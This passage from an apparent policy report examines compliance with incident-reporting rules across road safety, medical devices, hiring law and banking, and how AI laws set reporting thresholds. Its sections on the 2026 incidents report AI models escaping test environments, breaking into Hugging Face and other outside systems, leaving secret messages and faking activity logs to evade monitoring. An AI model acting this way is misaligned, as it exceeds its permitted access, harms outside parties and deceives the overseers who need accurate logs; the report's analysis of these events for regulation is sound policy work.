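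Government agencies can also comply mainly on paper. A 2023 presidential order required US federal agencies to appoint a chief AI officer. Gailmard and colleagues point out that many agencies gave the title to someone who already had a demanding job, such as the chief information officer. This satisfied the order, but it is doubtful that these people had much time for the new role. The agencies may have had no money to hire anyone else, so compliance that is mainly on paper doesn't prove bad faith.

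The state AI laws allow the same response. A frontier developer could write an incident policy, name a responsible executive and set up a committee that decides whether an event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". All of this would look good to an inspector, but if the committee meets once a quarter and always concludes that the risk didn't increase enough, the agency will receive no reports.

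A reasonable reply to Edelman and Krawiec is that structures adopted for show sometimes change what an organisation does. The people hired to run an equal opportunity office may believe in its purpose and push for it from inside, as Edelman also recognised. The sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested this in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), using workforce data from 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management. Workplaces that made a dedicated staff member or a committee responsible for the result saw broader increases, and their other programmes worked better too.

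This suggests that an agency should look at how a company has structured its reporting. An annual training course on incident reporting would probably change little. A named employee who sees the raw incident logs, has the authority to file a report and is accountable for missing reports is more promising. But the evidence comes from hiring and promotion, where a company can count the results, and it is harder to hold someone responsible for finding incidents when nobody knows how many there were.

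### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Road safety is the closest precedent for AI incident reporting because the products are themselves AI systems. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has ordered named companies to report certain crashes. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and brake but needs a human driver to pay attention throughout.

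A company must report a crash within five days if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact and the crash had a serious result. A result is serious if someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, a vehicle being towed also counts as a serious result, and most lesser crashes go into a monthly report.

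The order is stricter than the state AI laws about when the reporting period begins. A company has "notice" of a crash once it receives information about the crash from any source and in any form, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. It can't wait for its own inquiry to finish, as a developer in California might. The maximum penalty also grows with the delay, at $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single report that is 180 days late could in principle cost about $5 million.

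Filing is cheap by comparison. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that each report takes about two hours at an average labour cost of $126 an hour, or roughly $250. This excludes what a company spends on detecting crashes, but the effort of filling in the form can't explain much of the poor reporting under the order.

The best-known incomplete report came from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The report Cruise filed with NHTSA the next day was on time and in the right category, but it described only the collision and left out the dragging. Because a human driver had caused the first impact, the dragging was the one fact that pointed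 to a fault in Cruise's software.

Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million. It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024, paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with the US Department of Justice that November, and paid California's utilities regulator $112,500. Its other losses were far larger. California suspended its permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, and General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the report was not the only cause. But the permits were clearly worth more to Cruise than the fines, and a company that offers a chatbot usually has no such permit to lose.

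It is harder to say whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the evidence did not show intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Ten months later Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. If a law firm with access to the company's staff and messages did not find intent, an agency with only the report will rarely find it.

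#### Narratives that the public can't read

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but companies can ask it to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Outsiders need these fields to understand why a crash happened. NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the confidential words in a narrative.

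For the better part of a year, Tesla replaced every narrative in its reports on automated driving crashes with the same line about confidential business information, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles. No other operator of automated driving systems had fully redacted its reports. In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 narratives, and Electrek judged that Tesla's system was not at fault in most of the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator appears to have been driving the car in at least two cases. In July 2025 one of these operators took over after the safety monitor in the car asked for help, then sped up and drove over the kerb into a metal fence.

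If most of the hidden narratives were favourable to Tesla, Tesla probably didn't decide crash by crash what to conceal. A blanket policy is easier for a legal department, because nobody has to judge each narrative and outsiders can't tell from a redaction whether a crash is embarrassing.

NHTSA receives the full text, so these redactions withhold information only from the public. They still weaken the system, because they make it harder for outsiders to notice a pattern that the agency has missed or question why it hasn't acted. Tesla's reports on driver assistance were still largely redacted in September 2026. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* describes how its reporters match the redacted reports, one at a time, to fatal accidents in the local news. (FSD, or "Full Self-Driving", is Tesla's more advanced driver assistance.) *Tesla Autopilot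 or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that such work had identified three more deadly crashes by November. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and readers would need the redacted narratives to judge whether it did.

In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets but objects to letting companies redact accounts of how a crash occurred. NHTSA answers that it must follow federal law on confidential information and will keep reviewing what it can release.

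#### Late reports and wrong categories

NHTSA (2025) also found numerous reports from Tesla about crashes that had occurred several months or more earlier. The rules required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla sent many of the reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. It told NHTSA that a data collection problem had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

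In September 2025, NHTSA followed up with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter listing more than 120 possibly late reports. The agency asked Tesla when it first had notice of each crash, which system outages had affected its reporting since 2021, and whether faulty communication modules in the cars had contributed. It also asked about a potentially more serious problem, having received information about crashes with Autopilot or FSD engaged that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might never have reported to NHTSA.

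If NHTSA treated each of the 120 reports as a separate violation in one related series, an average delay of 42 days would reach the $139 million maximum. That penalty is theoretical, and neither document accuses Tesla of hiding crashes on purpose. A data fault could plausibly explain a batch of late reports, since a company that repairs a broken system will find all the missed crashes at once, but it is a less obvious explanation for the reports that came in one by one.

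There is less evidence about companies placing events in a milder category than they belong in, though they have an incentive to do so. A robotaxi crash must be reported within five days if an injured person goes to hospital, but if the only damage is to a bumper, the report can wait until the middle of the following month. A company that labels its automated driving system as driver assistance also doesn't have to report minor crashes. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have mixed up the two types of system in their reports. But these errors look like confusion, because they went in both directions and a company that wanted to report less would have no reason to label driver assistance as automated driving.

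A crash can also change category for innocent reasons. Tesla first recorded one 2025 collision as property damage only and later updated the report to include a hospital visit, according to Particle News' *Tesla's Austin robotaxi pilot hits 14 crashes as reports show redactions*. People sometimes go to hospital hours after a crash, so the change may show that the duty to update is working. An agency would need many such cases, and would need to know when the company learned of each injury, before it could suspect the company of habitually leaving injuries out of its first reports.

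#### Where the order stands in 2026

The 2025 version of the order relaxed several duties. Companies previously had to report deaths and injuries within one day and provide an update after ten. They had complained that this forced them to keep staff available on weekends and made errors more likely, and NHTSA found that it often didn't follow up for several days. NHTSA therefore moved the deadline to five days, which seems sensible, because a faster report has little value if nobody reads it promptly.

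A more doubtful change is that NHTSA no longer requires companies with no crashes to confirm this every month. Dropping these nil reports saves companies some work, but each report was also a formal statement that could turn out to be false. A company that signed one while it had notice of a crash took a greater risk than a company that merely failed to file. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version does not meaningfully address underreporting.

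In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it is for now and announced plans to make it a permanent regulation. The order then covered 106 companies, and the agency expected about 9,574 reports a year. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) also rejects proposals for independent verification of the reports. The agency says that verification would delay the reports and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. That is a fair argument for cars, because a serious crash leaves wreckage and usually brings the police. But if a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a private conversation, there may be no second record to compare the report with.

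### Medical devices

Medical device makers in the United States must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, which is large enough to show how common late reporting is.

A team of US researchers analysed 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, and compared the date on which each company learned of the event with the date on which its report arrived. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises the results:

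| When the report arrived | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days, on time | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 of the medical device reports, or 13.6%, were demonstrably late. The share is 16% if reports without usable dates are excluded. Some summaries state that almost a third were late, which is too strong because that group includes the reports without usable dates. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) quotes the researchers' description of all 1.29 million or so reports in the group as "not demonstrably submitted" by the deadline.

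Companies left the date blank in almost one report in six, which makes it impossible for the FDA to show that they missed the deadline for those reports. Nobody knows how many of these blanks were deberate. An online form that rejects reports without a valid date would prevent most of them at little expense, although a company could still enter a false date.

Two thirds of the late reports took more than six months to arrive. If companies had missed the deadline mainly because they needed a little more time to confirm the facts, most late reports would have arrived soon after day 30.

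Of the reported deaths, 7.4% were demonstrably late, compared with 12.8% of injuries and 14% of malfunctions. This is mildly reassuring, since the economic argument that companies hide their worst incidents implies that reports of deaths should be late most often. Companies may well have procedures that give priority to deaths. But the database contains only events that somebody eventually reported, so a death that a company never reported is missing from these figures. Researchers can find such gaps only by going to another source, such as hospital records. The figures by device class are more consistent with the economic argument. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class and 6.9% for the lowest.

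Late reporting was also highly concentrated. Three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, as did 13 devices, including infusion pumps and glucose monitors. Most companies therefore seem able to meet the deadline, so 30 days is probably not too short. The FDA could address much of the problem by talking to those three companies. The researchers could not determine why manufacturers were late, but suggested that more active enforcement could deter late reporting, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

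#### AI devices with no reports at all

The FDA's adverse event database contains few reports about medical software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports for software-only products among 5.1 million reports for all devices from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000. Cohen (2025) examined the adverse event data for about 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the agency's existing system for monitoring AI devices after sale is insufficient for judging whether they are safe and effective.

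In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the consultancy Hardian Health describes a more recent search of the same database for AI products sold as standalone software. It found ten product categories, containing 244 authorised devices, with no adverse event reports or recalls. Most of these devices help radiologists, for example by flagging scans that may show cancer or a fracture. The consultancy considers three explanations: nobody uses the devices, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It rejects the first two because American radiologists use such tools widely and readily describe the tools' mistakes.

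Hardian Health advises companies on regulation, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat its search. Its conclusion is probably mostly right. A fourth explanation is that many failures may not clearly meet the legal test. Suppose the FDA clears a program that finds 95% of tumours. When the program misses one of the other 5%, it has arguably performed as the company promised, and a radiologist missed the tumour too. The manufacturer can conclude in good faith that the device neither malfunctioned nor contributed to the harm. Each decision not to report may be defensible, but together these decisions leave the FDA with no information on 244 products.

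This problem is worse with general-purpose AI. Chatbots are widely known to make mistakes, so a developer can describe almost any harmful answer as an ordinary error within the model's expected performance. The developer could then classify the hospital overdose as a known limitation and blame the nurse for not catching it.

Two manufacturers reported more problems than their competitors. The company behind RayStation, a program for planning radiotherapy, filed more than 90 reports of its own small issues, none of which led to a recall. HeartFlow, which makes software that simulates blood flow to the heart, regularly reviews its own results and reports possible missed diagnoses. These companies show that AI devices can produce useful reports when somebody looks for failures. But their records in the database are far worse than those of their silent competitors, which puts honest reporters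 at a competitive disadvantage.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires published audits rather than incident reports, but it shows what happens when companies can decide for themselves whether a duty applies. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year, publish the results, and post a notice for job applicants.

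For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The law gives employers a great deal of discretion over whether their tool is covered. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or outweighs every other factor in the decision. An employer whose recruiters also read each CV can decide that its tool is not covered, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An employer without a published audit may therefore be breaking the law, relying on this exception or using no such tool. The researchers call this result null compliance because the absence of an audit does not show which explanation applies, so the study cannot establish how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law.

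Employers also have a good reason to prefer the exception. The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, and a rate below 80% of the highest group's is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Publishing such a figure could help rejected applicants sue, so the published audits may come mostly from employers with good results.

The published notices and audits did not help applicants much either. Job seekers can't be expected to find or use them, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which summarises work with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute.

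The city agency responsible for the law mostly missed this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The difference lies in how hard each body looked, so an agency's own count of violations is poor evidence that companies comply.

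A fairly simple remedy for null compliance, in principle, is to require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement saying whether it uses a covered tool, an exempt tool (and why it is exempt), or neither. Failing to file would then be a violation, and filing a false statement would be a more serious one. The state AI laws could similarly require developers to file a short statement about incidents they investigated and decided not to report.

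A dispute over California's AI law concerns a different gap, between a company's published policy and its conduct. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published a framework under which it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released three models, among them GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. OpenAI responded that it is confident it complies. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

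This allegation concerns risk assessments, not incident reports. If it is correct, the case is close to what Edelman described, since the company would have written a visible document to satisfy a law while continuing its older practice. The cause could also be poor coordination between the people who wrote the new framework and those who test the models.

### Telling bad faith from confusion and lack of capacity

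A company may file a late or empty report because it is hiding something, misunderstands the rule, or lacks the staff or systems to comply. An agency needs to know which, because the wrong remedy can make things worse. A confused company threatened with a larger fine may start to report everything, and a company that is hiding something will use any extra time to prepare a better story.

One clue is whether the errors favour the company. People who misunderstand a form make mistakes in both directions, as carmakers did when they mixed up driver assistance and automated driving. Suppose an agency finds 20 reports from one developer in the wrong category, 17 of them in a milder category than they should be. If each honest mistake were equally likely to go either way, 17 or more would err on the mild side only about once in 780 times. Such a pattern is a good reason to ask when the company learned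 the facts, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because honest early reports also tend to understate harm that becomes clear later.

An agency can also compare companies that make similar products. If nearly all makers of infusion pumps report late, the deadline or the form may be at fault, and the agency should fix that first. If only one is late, the cause lies within that company. Size also matters, because a start-up with ten employees may have nobody whose job includes reporting, while a large frontier developer has much less of an excuse.

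If companies report poorly because they are confused, they need clearer definitions, worked examples and someone at the agency who answers questions before the deadline. If they lack capacity, they need shorter forms, realistic deadlines and software that fills in what their systems already record. NHTSA addressed capacity when it extended its reporting deadline from one day to five. The extension would not have helped with Cruise, which reported the crash the next day but omitted the most important part. If companies act in bad faith, someone has to check their reports against other evidence, and penalties have to exceed what the companies gain.

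It often makes sense for an agency to start with cheaper remedies, such as explaining the rule and simplifying the form, because they also help to identify bad faith. A company that keeps making the same mistake afterwards has fewer excuses. NHTSA can test Tesla's explanation by checking its reports on later crashes. If a data fault caused the delays and Tesla has repaired it, those reports should arrive within five days of notice. If more reports arrive months late, they would need a different explanation.

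## Deciding which events must be reported

A company can be late with a report, or leave something out of it, only if the law requires the report. The reporting threshold determines which events companies must report, and lawmakers face two choices when they set it. The first is whether to cover only a few severe events or a broader range. The second is whether to require reports only after an incident has harmed someone or to include near misses, such as a tenfold overdose that a nurse catches in time.

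A narrow rule can still include near misses. Aircraft operators in the United States must immediately notify accident investigators of an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if everyone lands safely, but they don't have to do so for most smaller faults. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are also narrow, but they depend almost entirely on harm. An agency learns little from such a rule, because the government will hear about an event that kills 50 people even without a report.

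### An incident below California's threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Three of the four clauses in the states' shared definition of a critical safety incident do not cover this event. Most people would say that OpenAI lost control of the models, since they left the environment it had confined them to. But the clause on loss of control, like the one on access to model weights, requires death or bodily injury, and nobody was killed or injured. The clause on catastrophic harm mentions unsupervised cyberattacks, but the incident fell far below its thresholds for casualties and damage.

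That leaves the clause on deception, which doesn't require harm. Soon after the incident, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the clause's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each of them uncertain.

At that point, the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the models had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking a log looks a lot like deception to get around monitoring, so the deception now seems easier to establish. The exception for evaluations is probably not an obstacle either, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes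 the kind of test OpenAI was running. The text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability.

"Materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest condition to apply, and a company's lawyers could in good faith decide either way. Models that carry out a cyberattack without being told to have arguably demonstrated exactly the risk the law describes. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of a mass-casualty event, and that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the potential consequences of its actions. The statute also gives no baseline for measuring an increase.

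The state interpreted the threshold narrowly. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so the office might answer differently today. Until it does, other developers can cite its statement when they decide not to report something similar.

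At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. With a reporting threshold this high, an absence of reports could mean that every company is complying or that none is. Missing audits under New York City's hiring law were ambiguous in the same way.

California lawmakers had considered a lower threshold. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), the July 2025 draft required developers to report theft or unauthorised modification of a model's core code that could lead to safety risks. An amendment of 5 September limited this to cases of injury or death. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, lists the narrower incident categories among the changes made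 to address opponents' concerns. New York's legislature had passed a bill that covered incidents providing "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but the version that takes effect in 2027 uses California's wording.

The amendment removed the most useful kind of warning. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored California's bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. Authorities have some chance to prepare if the developer reports the theft that week, but they lose that chance if the developer has to report only once somebody is hurt.

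### How the incident came to light

The public learned about the July incident anyway, but that is weak evidence that the narrow threshold did little damage, because OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on 16 July. By the time OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, an investigation might well have led to OpenAI even if it had said nothing.

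Other disclosures are better evidence for voluntary reporting. One day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. All three companies disclosed these events publicly, though no state law required them to tell anyone.

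The voluntary record still had gaps. Around the start of September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which AI agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation into the July incident. According to Mission Local, it limited METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, to examining 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Under mandatory reporting, the state would at least choose the questions, though California's form shows that these reports could also contain little detail.

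### The dispute over EU law

OpenAI also told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

The contrary reading relies on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, since OpenAI's models were in an internal test. MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, reports that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that nobody is sure how it applies when a model breaks out of a closed test and affects real systems. The Commission says that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it will assess each incident separately.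 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

The case for a duty to report looks stronger on these facts. OpenAI named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one it described as pre-release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the exemption would be hard to apply to it. The exemption is meant to spare laboratories paperwork, so it would be odd if it covered an attack on another company's servers.

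Even if the Act applies, the event must be a "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in that definition are vague or undefined. For example, unauthorised access to personal data might breach legal duties that protect fundamental rights, but when KQED reported on the incident, it was unclear whether the models had taken any customer or partner data.

The vaguer European duty was broad enough that OpenAI notified the regulator, while California's precise one did not lead to a report. This is only one case, and OpenAI was already under public scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, so it apparently didn't have a full count yet.

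### Why more reports can carry less information

Banking shows how lowering the reporting threshold, the obvious response to the July incident, can go wrong. Banks must report transactions they suspect of involving money laundering, and regulators can fine them if they miss one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models the effect of raising these fines.

The bank never knows for certain that a transaction is criminal, so it roughly estimates the probability for each one and decides whether to file a report. The government has limited resources to investigate and relies on the reports to decide where to look. The bank pays a fine if a transaction it didn't report later proves to be criminal, but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent one.

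In a simplified version, q is the probability that a transaction is criminal, and c, p and F are the filing cost, detection probability and penalty, as in the earlier inequality. The bank reports when

c < q × p × F

so a higher fine lowers the level of suspicion at which it files. Suppose that filing costs $100 and p is one in ten. Of 1,000 transactions, 20 have a 50% chance of being criminal, 180 have a 5% chance, and 800 have a 0.5% chance.

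| Fine | Bank reports if q is above | Reports | Criminal transactions among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| $100,000 | 1% | 200 | 19 | 9.5% |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% |

At the highest fine, the bank reports every transaction, so it has no reason to spend money examining them, and its reports don't help the government decide where to look. With no fine, the bank would report nothing, which is equally uninformative. The best fine is somewhere in between. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks think before they file.

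The evidence fits the model. US banks filed roughly three times as many suspicious activity reports in 2005 as in 2000, while penalties for failing to file one grew heavier. Takáts observes that money laundering prosecutions fell as reports rose, although estimates of the amount of laundering didn't fall. These trends aren't a controlled test of the model, because American investigators had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and a report can be useful to them without leading to a prosecution for laundering.

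Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is a second example. Organisations must report a personal data breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and they can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of turnover if they don't. In the first months after the law took effect in 2018, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office took about 500 calls a week on its breach line. About a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to the office's staff, that they had nothing to report. In *GDPR: One Year On* (2019), the office counted about 14,000 breach reports, up from about 3,300 the year before. More than 82% of the cases it closed needed no action from the organisation.

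Some of those reports were still useful, because an organisation may have fixed the problem before it filed. But the European Commission evidently thinks the threshold is too low. In November 2025 it proposed that organisations notify regulators only of breaches likely to create a high risk.

How much a broad reporting rule harms an agency depends on how many reports the agency can read and how well it can sort them. Suppose it can examine 100 reports a year. If a narrow rule brings in 100 reports, 40 of them serious, the agency can examine them all. If a broad rule brings in 2,000 reports that include the same 40, an agency that picks at random will find about two of them.

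| Rule | Reports | Serious ones among them | How the agency picks 100 | Serious ones it finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 40 | Reads them all | 40 |
| Broad | 2,000 | 40 | At random | 2 |
| Broad | 2,000 | 40 | At random from those a quick check has flagged | About 25 |
| Broad | 2,000 | 60 | At random from those a quick check has flagged | About 33 |

The quick check in the table, which flags 80% of the serious reports and 5% of the others, recovers most of the loss. In the last row, the broad rule also brings in 20 serious incidents that the narrow rule missed, but the agency still finds fewer than 40 because it can read only 100 of the 145 flagged reports. If the agency hired enough people to read all 145, it would find 48, and the broad rule would be better.

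An agency that wants a lower reporting threshold should first plan how it will sort the reports. In the banking model, the government can't check how suspicious a bank was of a transaction. An AI incident form could require facts that someone can verify later, such as whether the model reached a system outside the company and whether anyone needed medical treatment. California hasn't yet decided how it will triage incident information, a design choice that Ziosi's Carnegie report discusses.

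### How many reports a broader AI rule would bring

A broader rule would flood an agency with reports only if the events it covers were common. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of cases in which AI agents clearly acted against the intentions of their developers or users. Even if the true number were several times higher, a small office could read a report on every one.

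A low reporting threshold makes sense for escapes, thefts and attacks on outsiders, but applying it to harmful chatbot answers could produce too many reports. If a chatbot holds 500 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 contains dangerous medical advice, a rule covering all such advice would produce 5,000 reports a day. Ordinary bad answers therefore need a test based on serious harm or some form of sampling.

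The defensive over-reporting that Takáts describes arises when fines are heavy and it is unclear what must be reported. The American state laws carry little risk of this because their fines are fairly small and their definition of a reportable event excludes almost everything. The risk is greater in the EU, where the maximum fines are much larger and the definition is vague.

### A mandatory core with voluntary reporting below it

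Under Gailmard and colleagues' hybrid, developers must report a narrow class of severe events, and everyone can report other events voluntarily. This avoids much of the dilution because developers would face fines only for failing to report severe events. Those are easier to recognise, so developers would not need to file hundreds of doubtful reports to protect themselves.

The 2026 incidents expose a weakness in this tiered approach. If "severe" means that people have been hurt, the Hugging Face incident belongs in the voluntary tier, and companies could choose whether to report the events that an agency most needs to hear about early. When disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI spoke about the Hugging Face incident after the victim had gone public, and it did not disclose the German incident.

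The proposal works better if lawmakers define the mandatory core by the kind of event as well as the damage it causes. A model's unauthorised access to someone else's systems or the theft of a frontier model's weights would then be reportable even if it did no harm. Airlines must likewise report an in-flight fire even if it does no harm.

Lawmakers could also add a middle tier, in which an agency requires regular counts of incidents but not a full report on each one. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log all incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, and the counts could come from those logs. California already has a suitable channel, because large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable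 schedule. Including a count of escapes would add little work, and the office could ask for details if the number rose suddenly.

None of this helps much with the overdose that the nurse caught. It would stay in the voluntary tier, and the hospital has little to gain by reporting it.

### Writing a near-miss trigger

Several people have proposed wording that would cover events that caused no harm. The table shows whether the main versions would cover the Hugging Face incident, the escape in which a model posted to GitHub, and a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. These answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on any of them.

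| Trigger | Hugging Face incident | Escape and post to GitHub | Theft of weights, no injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law as enacted | Disputed; the state says no | Probably not | No |
| New York's original bill | Probably | Possibly | Probably |
| OpenAI's proposed definition | Yes | Probably not | No, if a person is the thief |
| Arnold and Llerena's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI published its proposal asking California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, as Constantin reports. The word "could" is an improvement because an incident would count even if no harm had occurred yet. But the definition closely follows what had just happened to Hugging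 Face. It would not cover a model that deceived its own developer or did something dangerous entirely inside the company.

OpenAI had lobbied against the law in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a business executive who suggested that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. That may be true of the monitoring and security duties OpenAI proposed, but it is a weak objection to a wider reporting duty, since a short report costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

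Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Of the four triggers, this one has the best coverage but is the vaguest. A company would have to guess what the government already understands and, facing a large fine, might report every surprising test result. Arnold and Llerena limit this problem by requiring only a light report under the wide trigger and reserving more demanding reports for the narrower categories.

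California hasn't yet chosen between these approaches. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development and state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The governor's summary does not define a new reporting threshold. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

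### Examples, rule changes and early notices

Official examples can make a broad trigger less vague. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 includes practical scenarios and lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. These show what can start a serious incident, but a company still has to decide whether the resulting harm was serious enough. An example that settles whether to report would be more useful, such as "a company must report a model under test that logs in to another company's server without permission, even if the model changes nothing there". Lawyers may treat anything missing from the list as exempt, so examples work best alongside a general clause.

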